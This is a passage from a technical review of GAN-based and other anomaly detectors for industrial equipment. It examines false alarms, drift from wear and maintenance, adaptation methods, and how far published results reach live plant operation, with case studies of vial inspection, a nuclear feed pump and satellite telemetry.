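Li and colleagues argue that false alarms are tolerable in intrusion detection if they are not excessive. The versions with the best recall do not meet that condition, since on SWaT the alarm would have been on for about 108 of the 110 hours of normal operation.

On cost alone, the defence is stronger than this suggests. If operators act on every correct flag, the best-recall version on SWaT costs less than the best-F1 version when a missed second of attack costs more than about 20 times as much as a second of false alarm. A missed attack on a water plant could well cost that much. However, this ratio depends on attacks making up 12% of the test data. If they made up 0.1%, the ratio would have to be about 2,700.

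The best-recall version flags 98% of readings, and the 2% it does not flag are almost certainly free of attacks. Clearing that 2% is its only difference from an alarm that is always on, so a plant owner who accepted the cost argument could do nearly as well without the detector, by treating every reading as an attack.

The argument also assumes that operators keep responding to alarms. If they acted on 90% of the correct flags from the best-F1 version, they would catch 57% of the attack time. To match that with the best-recall version, they would have to act on 57% of its correct flags, even though seven in eight flags were false and the alarm almost never stopped. The guidance and the experience on ships give little reason to expect operators to respond that often under those conditions.

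### Reducing false alarms

Hundman and colleagues measured the effect of pruning on 105 labelled anomalies in the NASA data.

| Threshold method | Real anomalies found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic threshold, no pruning | 89 | 93 | 48.9% | 84.8% |
| Dynamic threshold with pruning | 84 | 12 | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| Bell-curve threshold | 70 | 10 | 87.5% | 66.7% |

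Pruning removed 81 false alarms but also five real detections, so it was worthwhile if missing an anomaly was less than about 16 times as bad as raising a false alarm. A maintenance planner would probably accept that trade, but a safety engineer might not.

The dynamic threshold also did better than the bell-curve method, finding 14 more anomalies at the same precision. For each batch of data, the program tries thresholds from 2.5 to 10 standard deviations above the mean error. A threshold scores higher if removing the errors above it causes a large percentage fall in the mean and standard deviation, and lower if it flags many points or many separate stretches. This method doesn't require labels or the assumption that errors follow a bell curve.

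The precision of 87.5% would not hold in daily use. The test covered only channels with a known anomaly, for about five days around each one, and Hundman and colleagues acknowledge that this made precision look too good. In the live system, they also set a minimum score for channels that raised too many alarms. Once engineers have confirmed several false alarms on a channel, the minimum can be set near the highest score among those alarms. They say this played an important part in improving precision but give no figure for it. A real fault that scores below the minimum goes unreported.

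Better processing does not make up for a poor anomaly score. Geiger and colleagues applied the same moving threshold and pruning to MAD-GAN, but it still did worse than ARIMA on every dataset.

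## Drift in machines, sensors and operating conditions

These thresholds work only if a healthy machine keeps producing scores like those in its training record. Over months or years this often stops being true, because sensors age, production changes and technicians replace parts. Engineers call the resulting change in normal data "drift".

### Four causes of drift

| Cause | Change in the pump's data | Effect on a model of past normal data |
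|---|---|---|
| Ageing sensor | One signal slowly departs from the others | The residual grows in that sensor, although the pump is healthy |
| New product or load | Several signals jump together | The model has no close match, so most windows score high until the old product returns |
| Season | Temperatures rise and fall over a year | A model that has seen only summer data raises alarms every winter |
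| Maintenance | A signal jumps to a lasting new level | The detector raises false alarms or misses faults, depending on the direction |

In *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026) trained four standard detectors, including an autoencoder, on data from the main product of a simulated steel rolling mill that processes four products. All four detectors tended to flag both a bearing failure and the rarer products.

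Maintenance can hide faults as well as cause false alarms. Tveten and Stakkeland (2024), in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, collected 162 years of data from 45 motors on 15 ships. They trained a model to predict the temperature of a motor's windings from its power, speed and cooling, then monitored the actual temperature minus the predicted one. On one motor, this residual averaged zero before maintenance changed the cooling and about −7 degrees afterwards.

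A fault that heated those windings by 7 degrees would bring the residual back to zero. The GAN detectors described earlier use absolute differences, so they would flag the healthy, cooler motor, and their anomaly scores would fall as it began to overheat.

### What a small shift does to the alarm rate

Suppose a healthy pump is scored once a minute and its scores follow a bell curve. With a threshold four standard deviations above the mean, the pump gives a false alarm about every 22 days. If drift raises the mean by two standard deviations, the threshold is only two standard deviations above it, and false alarms rise to about 33 a day.

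Real scores usually have heavier tails than a bell curve. With the exponential distribution from the previous section, the same threshold gives about 10 false alarms a day before the shift and 72 after it. This is a much smaller proportional increase than with the bell curve, but only because the false alarm rate was already high before the shift.

A downward shift in the scores makes the detector miss more faults. If a fault raises the average score by five standard deviations, 84% of the faulty windows exceed the original threshold. If the scores then drift down by two standard deviations, only 16% do.

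### When the drift is the fault

Slow wear also changes the data gradually, which complicates the obvious remedy of updating the model. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists the ageing and degradation of industrial equipment as a source of drift, but this is also the process that a monitor should detect. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) calls the problem "drift-anomaly ambiguity" and considers it inherent wherever drift and anomalies coexist.

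Suppose the pump normally vibrates at 2.0 mm/s, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the alarm sounds at four standard deviations above the mean, or 2.8 mm/s. A bearing then begins to wear, which adds 0.1 mm/s to the vibration each month. The table compares a fixed model with one that relearns the mean and standard deviation from the previous month's data. For the second model, the table gives the rate just before each update, when the model is most out of date.

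| Months of wear | Average vibration | Alarms a day, fixed model | Alarms a day, monthly retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 mm/s | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2.3 mm/s | 9 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 2.6 mm/s | 228 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 2.9 mm/s | 996 | 0.7 |

After nine months the pump vibrates 45% more than it did when healthy, but the retrained model still gives less than one alarm a day because it only compares the bearing with the same bearing when it was slightly less worn. A GAN learns far more than a mean and a standard deviation, but updating it monthly would also train its generator to reproduce the vibration of a bearing that was already worn the month before.

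An engineer can guard against this by running the original model, or a simple vibration limit, alongside the updated one. However, the original model will also keep raising alarms about every harmless change since it was trained.

### Monitoring the input data

One response to drift is to keep the same model and test whether its inputs have changed. A program compares a recent batch of readings with a reference batch, and an engineer investigates if the two batches differ too much.

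These tests also produce false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five of them once a day for 30 days on census records that had not drifted. The population stability index, which divides values into ten bins and compares the share in each, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records. It raised one on 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than two days with batches of 200. A batch of 50 puts only about five records in each bin, so chance produces large differences.

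The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, averaged fewer than one false alarm in 30 days. It detected up to 90% of the days with real drift, while maximum mean discrepancy detected almost none. Singh's false alarm figures for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test look surprisingly low, because a test at the 5% level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days even if it checks only one variable.

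Even a perfect test for change would show only that the data had changed, not why. In the rolling-mill data, a change detector found all four changes within 50 samples of their true positions. Three came from new products and one from the bearing failure, but the detector could not distinguish the failure from the product changes.

To separate them, Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues adapted a classifier to the data after each change and used SHAP to show which sensors influenced it. The influence of current and torque at the damaged rolling stand changed clearly during the failure, and an expert had named those two signals as the most important for bearing wear. The method needs labelled examples and leaves the final decision to an operator. The researchers also acknowledge that gradual changes remain among the hardest problems, so the case of the slowly wearing bearing is still unsolved.

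### Accounting for the operating state

If the change comes from a new speed or product, the detector can compare each reading with what is normal for that speed or product. Chang and Ghafariasl (2025), in *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions*, describe control charts that already do this. These short-run charts subtract each product's target value from the reading and divide the result by that product's standard deviation, so several products can share one chart.

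*Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* applies a similar idea to an autoencoder. The method separates control variables, such as a speed setting, from sensor measurements, such as vibration, and adapts to each differently. The paper reports substantial improvements over other adaptation methods at two multiphase flow facilities.

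The method assumes that a change in the control variables does not necessarily indicate a fault. That is reasonable when an operator chooses a new speed, but controllers also react to faults. If the pump's impeller wears and the controller raises the speed to maintain the flow, the detector may treat the higher speed as a new operating condition and adapt to it.

*Learning, fast and slow* (2025) adds a check for when a model's errors become too large. The program tests whether the current inputs fall in an operating region the model already covers. If they do, an unfamiliar speed or load cannot explain the errors, so the engineer should suspect the machine or its sensors.

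### Retraining and smaller corrections

Tveten and Stakkeland call periodic retraining arguably the most common approach to drift in practice. If retraining is too infrequent, drift goes uncorrected for weeks. If the training data include periods before and after a change, the model's accuracy becomes unpredictable. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (2024), a study of a fusion device, explains that when a model is trained on the whole history, outdated samples come to dominate the training set and slow adaptation. The study therefore gives recent samples more weight. For the worn bearing, however, slow adaptation would be an advantage.

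Some methods try to keep faults out of the new training data. *Unsupervised Fault Detection in Varying Operating Conditions* (2019) tests a model on two weeks of new data at a time and adds the data to the training set only if the share of false alarms is low enough. A plant does not know which of its alarms are false, so it would have to count all of them. The rule would then admit data from a slowly wearing bearing that causes less than one alarm a day, and reject data from a healthy machine that causes hundreds when it starts making a new product.

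*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending anomaly decisions after a change of regime until the model has retrained on representative new data. This prevents many false alarms but leaves the machine unmonitored just after the change. In *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (2024), the model learns new data only after an operator has labelled them normal, which helps only if the operator can recognise early wear.

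Tveten and Stakkeland avoid full retraining by correcting only the average residual. To find a lasting shift, their program computes the score √n × |average residual|, where n is the number of minutes since the suspected change. For one sensor, a shift of 7 degrees that lasts a day scores about 266. A shift of 1 degree would take 49 days to reach the same score. Once the score passes a limit, the program estimates the new average and removes it from later residuals.

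Tveten and Stakkeland tested this with simulated overheating in real motor data and found that it improved detection after sudden shifts. They define a fault as a large rise in temperature within a few hours, and drift as a smaller change that lasts more than a day. Those definitions suit overheating windings, but bearing wear that develops over months would count as drift, and the program would correct for it.

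### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation updates a detector while it is in use, without labels. Kim, Park and Choo (2023), in *When Model Meets New Normals*, apply it to an autoencoder with a method that later papers call M2N2. For each new window, the program takes four steps:

1. It updates a moving average of each signal, μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × (the window's average), where γ sets how slowly the average moves.
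2. It subtracts μ from the window, so the autoencoder sees only departures from the recent level.
3. It reconstructs the window, adds μ back and scores the error as usual.
4. It adjusts the autoencoder to reconstruct the unflagged moments better.

On the WADI water network, the method raised AUC from 0.49 to 0.62. The table shows how each part affected F1 on SWaT and on one series from the Mars Science Laboratory.

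| Version | SWaT | Spacecraft series |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.765 | 0.263 |
| Moving average only | 0.762 | 0.221 |
| Model updates only | 0.784 | 0.019 |
| Both | 0.784 | 0.440 |

On the spacecraft series, updating the model without a trend correction made the detector almost useless. Kim and colleagues suggest that such updates can overfit the model to data from before the shift. The SWaT result is also less impressive than it looks, because a detector that flagged only the longest attack in that dataset would score 0.79.

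The moving average would remove almost all of the bearing's slow rise in vibration. With one-minute windows and a γ of 0.9, μ would lag behind the rising level by about 0.00002 mm/s. Even with a γ of 0.9999, which averages over roughly a week, the lag would be 0.02 mm/s, or a tenth of the normal noise. The detector could still detect a change in the shape of the signal, unless the updated model had adapted to that change too.

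M2N2 never learns from flagged windows, so it cannot directly learn that a flagged but healthy state is normal. *CANDI* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2026) tries to find those false alarms. It collects healthy validation windows that scored above the threshold, then selects flagged windows with similar latent codes. It trains a small add-on network on the selected windows and leaves the original autoencoder unchanged.

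On one server in the SMD data, AUC was 0.72 without adaptation, 0.77 with M2N2 and 0.87 with CANDI. On SWaT, CANDI and M2N2 had about the same AUC, 0.89. Kim and colleagues chose five SMD servers with prominent drift, so the gains could be smaller on a more stable machine.

On the same server, about 11% of the samples that CANDI treated as false alarms were real anomalies. Counting the unflagged samples it also selected, it trained on 675 of the 943 anomalous samples in the test (72%). Detection still improved, but a method that trains on so many anomalies offers little protection against learning to treat a fault as normal.

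Better selection would not solve the whole problem. Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, compared a practical selection rule with an ideal one that used the test labels to exclude every anomaly. They ran both on all 180 combinations of nine datasets, four optimiser settings and five random seeds. They counted a gain as clear if the area under the precision-recall curve rose by more than half a percentage point.

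The practical rule gave a clear gain in 27 of the 180 combinations and the ideal rule in 90. Results varied greatly by dataset. With the ideal rule, the average gain was 33 points on PUMP, an industrial dataset, and 12 points on SWaT, but there was an average loss of 9 points on wearable-sensor data from people with Parkinson's disease. The overall proportions are very uncertain because there were only nine datasets.

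In all 180 combinations, the ideal updates reduced the reconstruction error on the data they used, but detection became worse in 75 of them. A lower error on healthy data therefore does not show that the detector has improved, and the same is true when deciding when to stop training.

Mao and colleagues also tested the adversarial detector USAD. The practical rule gave a clear gain in 29 of 180 combinations, so adversarial training did not make adaptation much more reliable.

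### Replaying old data with a generator

A network that trains only on recent data may lose what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. If the pump's detector updates all summer, it may flag normal readings the next winter as anomalies. Continual learning is the study of how to add new knowledge without this loss.

When operating conditions drift, GANs can be used directly for generative replay. A generator produces synthetic data from earlier conditions, and the program mixes them with new real data for the next round of training. *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay* (2026) traces the method to a pair of networks, a generator and a "solver" that performs the task. For a fault classifier, the old solver would label the synthetic data, and the new solver would train on both the labeled synthetic data and the new real data.

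Replay has several weaknesses:

- The generator can forget too. *Expert Routing with Synthetic Data for Continual Learning* (2024) explains that a generator retrained in sequence accumulates artefacts from its own noisy output. It also calls the Wasserstein GAN in the original method "quite outdated" and replaces it with a diffusion model for images.
- The labels can be wrong. *Continual Learning with Neuromorphic Computing* (2024) notes that GAN-based replay usually suffers from inconsistent labels.
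- Rare classes can disappear. *CADE* (2025), a study of surveillance video, warns that the generator may favour normal data and uses separate generators for normal and anomalous examples.

Small losses add up over repeated updates. Suppose start-ups make up 5% of the pump's data, and each new generator reproduces them at 80% of their share in its training data. After 12 monthly updates, start-ups would make up only 0.3% of the replayed data.

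Replay also does not prevent the detector from learning to treat a fault as normal. If the new data contain vibration from a worn bearing, the model will learn to accept it along with the old healthy vibration.

Published results on machinery are encouraging but do not show that GANs help. *Continual Learning with Diffusion-based Generative Replay for Industrial Streaming Data* (2024) reports less forgetting on the CWRU bearing data, but its generator is a diffusion model. *Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis* (2025) uses a restricted form of experience replay, which normally stores some real examples. It reports average accuracy of up to 89% across operating conditions, with very little forgetting.

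Storing real data is often simpler than using a generator. A year of one-minute averages from the pump's three sensors takes up about 6 megabytes, so the plant could keep all of it. A generator makes more sense for raw vibration data, which would fill hundreds of gigabytes a year at 12,000 readings a second, or for data that a company is not allowed to keep.

### Tests over months and years

Most of the evidence on adaptation comes from short records. SWaT covers 11 days, WADI 16 days and SMD five weeks, so none is long enough to capture months of bearing wear or a full cycle of seasons. The ship-motor data cover one to five years per motor, but Tveten and Stakkeland used boosted decision trees rather than a GAN to predict temperature. A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that followed a GAN detector on industrial machines through months or years of drift.

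AnoShift, an older benchmark spanning a decade, does include a GAN, but its data are network traffic. Detectors train on data from 2006 to 2010 and are tested on two later periods. The table gives AUCs from Kim, Park and Choo's comparison. Deep SVDD is a network that learns a compact region around normal data, and SO-GAAL is based on a GAN.

| Detector | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.87 | 0.35 |
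| Autoencoder | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Autoencoder with M2N2 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.55 | 0.49 |

A detector with an AUC below 0.5 tends to rank anomalies as more normal than normal data. The GAN had the highest score in the later period, but it was no better than guessing, and its score fell the least partly because it started low. M2N2 roughly doubled the autoencoder's AUC in the later period, but the autoencoder was still worse than guessing.

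Newer GAN papers still report averages that don't show drift. *Trans GAN-WT* (Kang, 2026) reports an F1 of 96% and a false alarm rate of 0.06% on wind turbine data. At one score a minute, that is about one false alarm a day. If the scores followed a bell curve and drifted upwards by two standard deviations, there would be about 155 false alarms a day.

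## Evidence from working plants and production lines

A detector in a working plant has to cope with drift, missing readings and unlogged maintenance all at once, so results from real plants should be better evidence than benchmark scores. However, papers use "real-world" and "industrial" to describe very different tests, some far more demanding than others.

### A ladder of evidence

The tests fall into five levels, from the least to the most demanding:

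1. Public dataset: researchers score the detector on data that someone else collected and published.
2. Laboratory rig: researchers run their own equipment and cause the faults on purpose.
3. Recorded plant data: the data come from a working plant, but researchers score them afterwards.
4. Live operation without authority: the detector scores data as they arrive, but nobody relies on its flags.
5. Live operation with consequences: a flag stops a machine, rejects a product or sends out a technician.

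The biggest step in testing is from recorded data to live operation, where researchers have to set the threshold before the data exist. With recorded data, they can choose the period, leave out awkward stretches and adjust the threshold after seeing the results.

When staff act on a detector's alarms, they change the evidence for whether those alarms were correct. If a technician replaces a pump's bearing after an alarm, the bearing can no longer fail and confirm the alarm. Someone then has to inspect the old bearing and record what they find.

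Test rigs can be more useful than working plants for some purposes, because researchers know which faults are present on a rig, while many plants have no such record. A rig with eight deliberate faults can reveal more about missed faults than five years of unlabelled plant data.

### A vial inspection line

One of the GANs closest to live use inspects medicine containers. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for an inspection machine made by Bonfiglioli Engineering. The machine stands at the end of a pharmaceutical production line and checks strips of five plastic vials for particles, burns, scratches and deformed plastic. Bubbles and droplets are normal, but they move around and can look like particles, which makes the task hard for conventional image processing.

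The network encodes and rebuilds each image, much as GANomaly does. In training, the program adds random blotches to about three-quarters of the images, and the network has to restore the clean versions. This discourages it from copying its input. In one test example, it rebuilt a burn mark as a bubble. The anomaly score is 1 minus the structural similarity between the image and its reconstruction. Structural similarity compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

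The training set has 2,815,200 images, but they show only 782 strips. A camera recorded each strip ten times in a laboratory copy of the production setup. Each recording gave 16 frames, from which the program made two composite images. It then cut each of these 18 images into 20 patches, covering four regions on each of the strip's five vials. This produced 3,600 images per strip, so the set contains far less variety than its size suggests.

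On the line, the machine takes three frames of each strip, which gives 60 patches. It rejects the whole strip if any patch scores above the threshold for its region. Depending on the region, between 99.66% and 99.94% of sound patches passed, but if the errors were independent, about 10% of sound strips would still fail at least one of the 60 checks. Ferrari and colleagues therefore retuned the thresholds for whole strips.

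The detector's test set was a kit from the client with 141 defective products and 120 sound ones. "Positive" seems to mean different things in different tables, which makes the results easy to misread. For single vials, the paper reports an accuracy of 98.70%, a true positive rate of 99.42% and a true negative rate of 95.81%. These figures are consistent only if about 80% of the vials were positive. No more than 54% can have been defective, so "positive" must mean sound. For whole strips, the figures fit a positive share of about 55%, which is close to the share of defective products, so "positive" means defective there.

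| Unit | Defective items caught | Sound items passed |
|---|---|---|
| Single vial | 95.8% | 99.4% |
| Whole strip | 96.9% | 94.7% |
| Whole strip, "per run" | 96.8% | 96.0% |

A reader who took "positive" to mean defective throughout would think that the system caught 99.4% of defective vials.

### The seven-of-ten rule

In the client's acceptance test, each product passes through the machine ten times. A product counts as correctly classified if at least seven of the ten runs give the right answer. The machine must do at least as well as human inspectors on the same kit.

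The "per run" figures are probably averages over single runs rather than results of this test, because 96.76% of the 141 defective products would be 136.4, which is not a whole number. If so, about 46 of the 1,410 runs with defective products gave the wrong answer. A product fails the test if at least four of its runs are wrong, so between 0 and 11 of the defective products would fail, depending on how the wrong runs were spread among them. By the same reasoning, between 0 and 12 of the 120 sound products would fail.

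The ten runs of each product are also not independent, because a scratch that is hard to see on the first run is probably hard to see on the second. If the detector got 136 of 141 products right, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 92% to 98%. Treating all 1,410 runs as independent would wrongly narrow the interval to about 96% to 98%. The paper leaves confidence intervals to a later analysis.

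The last two rows of the table are also hard to reconcile. All four thresholds were lower in the "per run" test than in the test before it. With lower thresholds, the detector can only reject more strips, yet it caught slightly fewer defective strips and passed more sound ones. The two rows cannot come from the same images scored in the same way, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The system's speed is similarly uncertain. The machine has half a second for each strip. At the stated 0.17 milliseconds per patch, 60 patches would take about 10 milliseconds, but the table for whole strips gives a mean time of 0.4873 with no unit. If that figure is in seconds, the system uses almost all of the available time.

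Ferrari and colleagues did not compare their detector with another, citing a confidentiality agreement, but they plan to do so later on public data. They have not published the images or the code. They also do not report a score for the human inspectors, whom the detector has to match, so nobody outside the project can tell whether 96.8% is better or worse. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Techniques for Anomaly Detection in Pharmaceutical Quality Control*, Ferrari writes that the results exceeded the client's requirements, but he gives no human score there either.

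The thesis also describes an earlier GAN, trained on 230,355 vial images that a camera on the line took during production. It classified 93.2% of the test images correctly, with an AUC of 0.98. Those are the best results from 30 epochs of training, so they may overstate the detector's performance.

The vial system is designed for live operation, in which it rejects any strip it flags. However, its published results belong with those from recorded plant data, because they come from a test kit and the tests ran on Bonfiglioli's servers. The kit's mix of products is also very different from a production line's. If one strip in 1,000 were defective, then at the "per run" rates the system would reject about 400 sound strips in every 10,000 to catch nine or ten defective ones. A manufacturer might accept that waste, because a missed defect could reach a patient.

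### A nuclear feed pump

In *Using artificial intelligence to detect human errors in nuclear power plants*, Gursel, Reddy and colleagues (2023) used data from a main feed pump at an American nuclear plant. They looked for human mistakes in measuring the pump rather than faults in the pump.

Fixed sensors recorded the pump's vibration and speed every minute from 2016 to 2020. Over the same period, workers took 844 vibration readings by hand. The GAN, another relative of GANomaly, learns how the two kinds of data normally relate. It flags manual readings that do not match the sensors, perhaps because a worker held the probe at the wrong angle. The researchers matched the timestamps, combined readings from different axes and kept only periods of steady running, which left 189 usable observations.

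Nobody had recorded which manual readings were wrong, so Gursel and colleagues assumed an error rate of 1%, 2.5%, 5% or 10% and used an older algorithm to label the most unusual observations as errors. They did this once with a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around normal data, and once with an isolation forest. They then compared how well the GAN and the algorithm that had not made the labels could recover them. The table gives averages over ten random splits of the data.

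| Labels from | Assumed error rate | GAN: "errors" caught | GAN: normal readings flagged | Rival: "errors" caught | Rival: normal readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 1% | 100% | 31% | 30% | 1% |
| One-class SVM | 2.5% | 100% | 35% | 20% | 3% |
| One-class SVM | 5% | 100% | 32% | 40% | 4% |
| One-class SVM | 10% | 63% | 18% | 17% | 3% |
| Isolation forest | 1% | 100% | 51% | 0% | 8% |
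| Isolation forest | 2.5% | 100% | 38% | 40% | 3% |
| Isolation forest | 5% | 100% | 41% | 20% | 7% |
| Isolation forest | 10% | 53% | 25% | 37% | 6% |

The paper's tables seem to have the sensitivity and specificity columns swapped. The paper defines sensitivity as the share of anomalies found, but the numbers in that column fit the normal readings. At the three lower rates, each test set has only one anomaly, so the share found in any one split must be 0 or 100%. Only the "specificity" column fits that pattern.

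The 100% figures are also less impressive because each split has only one anomaly. All ten splits draw on the same small pool of labelled "errors". At the 1% setting this pool has only three or four members, so catching the anomaly in every split means catching at most four different errors.

Gursel and colleagues conclude that the GAN generally did better than the methods it was compared with. Their main measure is the geometric mean, the square root of the share of anomalies caught times the share of normal readings left unflagged. In a split with one anomaly, a detector that misses it scores zero, however few false alarms it raises. A detector that catches it but wrongly flags half the normal readings still scores 0.71. The measure therefore favours detectors that flag a lot. That may suit this application, where a flag only means that a worker takes the reading again, but the measure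 would be a poor way to judge a control-room alarm.

A more basic problem is that the labels were produced by other algorithms. The SVM and the isolation forest flagged noticeably different observations as errors, so at least one of them must often have been wrong. A GAN that reproduces their labels may therefore not be detecting human mistakes.

Unlabelled plant data can still be used to estimate a minimum number of false alarms. Gursel and colleagues expect no more than 10% of manual readings to contain errors. At the three lower settings, the GAN flagged between a third and a half of the test readings. If 10% is the right limit, at least 70% of those flags were false, regardless of which readings were wrong. But nobody can tell how many real errors the GAN missed, because the total number of errors is unknown.

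To test detection on known errors, the researchers also took readings on a flow loop at the University of Tennessee. They took 32 readings correctly and made deliberate mistakes in eight more, such as rotating the probe or measuring the same place twice. Each test set had five correct readings and one mistake. The GAN caught the mistake in all ten splits at both settings, but it also flagged 16% of the correct readings at the first setting and 10% at the second. At the first setting, the SVM also caught every mistake but flagged 28% of the correct readings. These results are better evidence of detection than those from the nuclear plant, even though they come from a laboratory. There is still very little data, and a single false alarm in a test set gives a false alarm rate of 20%.

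### Generators and wind turbines

*Anomaly Detection in Power Generation Plants with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Atemkeng and Jimoh, 2023) used a year of fuel records from generators at telephone base stations in Cameroon. The operator had noticed irregular fuel use, and theft was one possible cause. The researchers labelled 35% of about 5,900 records as anomalous, using variables such as running time per day. Some generators had apparently run for more than 24 hours in a day, which a simple rule would catch without a GAN.

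On the original records, the GAN was 66% accurate but found only 1.5% of the anomalies. Labelling every record normal would have given 65% accuracy. Atemkeng and Jimoh then expanded the data to 187,281 records by adding random amounts to the originals, and accuracy rose to 99%.

The other reported figures do not support that accuracy. With the reported precision of 0.79 and recall of 0.80, accuracy would be about 85% if 35% of the test records were anomalous. It could reach 99% only if about 2% were. The reported F1 of 0.65 also does not match that precision and recall, which give an F1 of 0.79. The expansion made about 30 altered versions of each record, and the paper does not say whether versions of one record could end up in both the training and test data. If they could, the model may have been tested on altered versions of records it was trained on.

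Work on wind turbines also relies on recorded data. Kang developed Trans GAN-WT for the readings that turbine control systems store, and writes that current detection techniques still cannot meet wind farms' need for stable long-term operation. A high F1 score on stored readings does not show that Trans GAN-WT can meet that need.

Gigoni, Betti and colleagues (2019) show how a turbine fault detector can move from tests on past data to live use, although theirs did not use a GAN. In *A Scalable Predictive Maintenance Model for Detecting Wind Turbine Component Failures*, they first tested their system on two years of past data from 150 turbines in Italy and Romania, where it gave warnings up to two months before unplanned downtime. They then ran it in real time for 12 months, and it detected several anomalies early enough for operators to find the cause and schedule maintenance.

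### Satellite operators and TadGAN

TadGAN has closer links to industry than most GAN detectors. Geiger and colleagues thank the satellite operator SES in their paper, and TadGAN is part of Orion, free anomaly detection software from MIT. SES and two energy companies, Iberdrola and ScottishPower Renewables, supported later work on Orion. These links show that the companies were interested, but not that TadGAN worked on their equipment.

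The most detailed account of a trial is in *Sintel* (Alnegheimish, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which describes a framework built around Orion. The researchers worked with a satellite company whose spacecraft each produce about 37,000 signals. The company's engineers relied on fixed thresholds, which raised around 20 alarms a day. Setting the thresholds took so much work that the engineers could monitor only a few hundred signals.

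In the trial, six experts used the software on 16 signals that covered more than five years. The researchers then examined 110 events that the experts had tagged, of which the model had flagged 83 and missed 27. The experts judged 58 of the 110 to be normal, confirmed 11 as anomalies, added six themselves and left the rest for further investigation. Even if the model had flagged all 11 confirmed anomalies, they would make up only 13% of its 83 flags, although some of the unresolved events may also have been real anomalies.

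The mistakes show that deciding which readings to flag depends heavily on knowledge that is not in the signal. Engineers consider the strange readings produced by spacecraft manoeuvres normal. They also wanted a record of lunar eclipses, even though an eclipse can leave a signal's shape unchanged.

The account of the trial does not name the model, and Sintel offered several detectors besides TadGAN, so the results may not involve a GAN. A related paper, *MTV* (Liu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2021), also involved six spacecraft experts, but it evaluated the display that people use to investigate anomalies.

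*OrionBench* (Alnegheimish, Berti-Equille and Veeramachaneni, 2023) reports that a satellite company later asked about a new model called GANF, tried it on its own data and got valuable results. Despite its name, GANF is a normalising flow, a model that calculates how probable each piece of data is, so this was not a trial of a GAN.

*OrionBench* also tested TadGAN on 14 public datasets. TadGAN beat ARIMA on nine of them, but AER, an autoencoder that also predicts readings, beat TadGAN on 13. TadGAN was the second slowest of the 12 detectors and took about two hours on the longest signal.

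Better satellite data now exist. The *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024) uses real telemetry from three missions, covers different mission phases and real-time monitoring, and has scoring rules designed around the needs of spacecraft operators. For wind turbines, the dataset from Gück and colleagues links anomalies to faults that later occurred. Good results on either dataset would be stronger evidence for a GAN than the nuclear study, because the recordings are labelled, although the GAN would still have been tested only on recorded data.

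### Where the studies stand

The table places each system by its most demanding published test.

| System | Uses a GAN? | Most demanding published test |
|---|---|---|
| TadGAN | Yes | Public datasets |
| MAD-GAN | Yes | Water test beds with staged attacks |
| GANs for bearing faults | Yes | Laboratory rigs |
| Generator fuel records (Atemkeng and Jimoh) | Yes | Recorded plant data, labelled from the same variables |
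| Feed-pump readings (Gursel and colleagues) | Yes | Recorded plant data without error labels |
| Trans GAN-WT (Kang) | Yes | Recorded turbine data |
| Vial inspection (Ferrari and colleagues) | Yes | Recorded images of a client's test kit |
| Satellite trial (Alnegheimish and colleagues) | Not stated | Recorded telemetry, reviewed by experts |
| NASA's spacecraft detector | No | Live pilot on more than 700 channels |
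| Wind turbine monitor (Gigoni and colleagues) | No | Live operation for 12 months |

Researchers have not published results from live operation for any of the GANs in the table. The two systems with such results are a forecasting network and a combination of machine learning with statistical process control. Researchers in this field can therefore run live trials and publish the results.

Literature reviews are of limited help in judging how often GANs are used on real equipment. Sabuhi and colleagues kept 128 of 362 search results from 2020, requiring that each method had been tested at least once on real data. This excluded studies that used only simulated data, but a test on a public set of photographs was enough to qualify. Their six research questions cover the role of the GAN, its design, the data and the scoring, but not whether anyone had used the detector on working equipment.

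Yang and colleagues searched for work published up to the end of 2025 and concluded that industrial deployment of deep generative models is still at an early stage. They base this on a map of keywords that appear together in papers. Such a map shows what researchers write about, so it is only indirect evidence of what plants have installed.

### Unpublished results

A lack of published field results does not mean that GANs have failed in the field. A company with a good detector may want to keep it from competitors, and its customers may forbid publication, as the confidentiality agreement in the vial study shows. Adoption is also slow. Alnegheimish and colleagues estimate in *OrionBench* that users can take six to 12 months after a new method is published to decide whether to adopt it.

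Companies also have little reason to publish failures. If an operator switched off a GAN after a month of false alarms, the trial would probably never appear in a journal. Unpublished successes and failures could therefore both be common, and the published papers do not show which are more common. The lack of published trials would be evidence against GANs only if companies were more likely to publish successes than failures. That is plausible, since a supplier can advertise a success, but the evidence against GANs would still be weak.

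A supplier could show a plant owner unpublished alarm records from other sites under a confidentiality agreement, including false alarms and faults the detector missed.

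## What a safety claim for a GAN monitor would need

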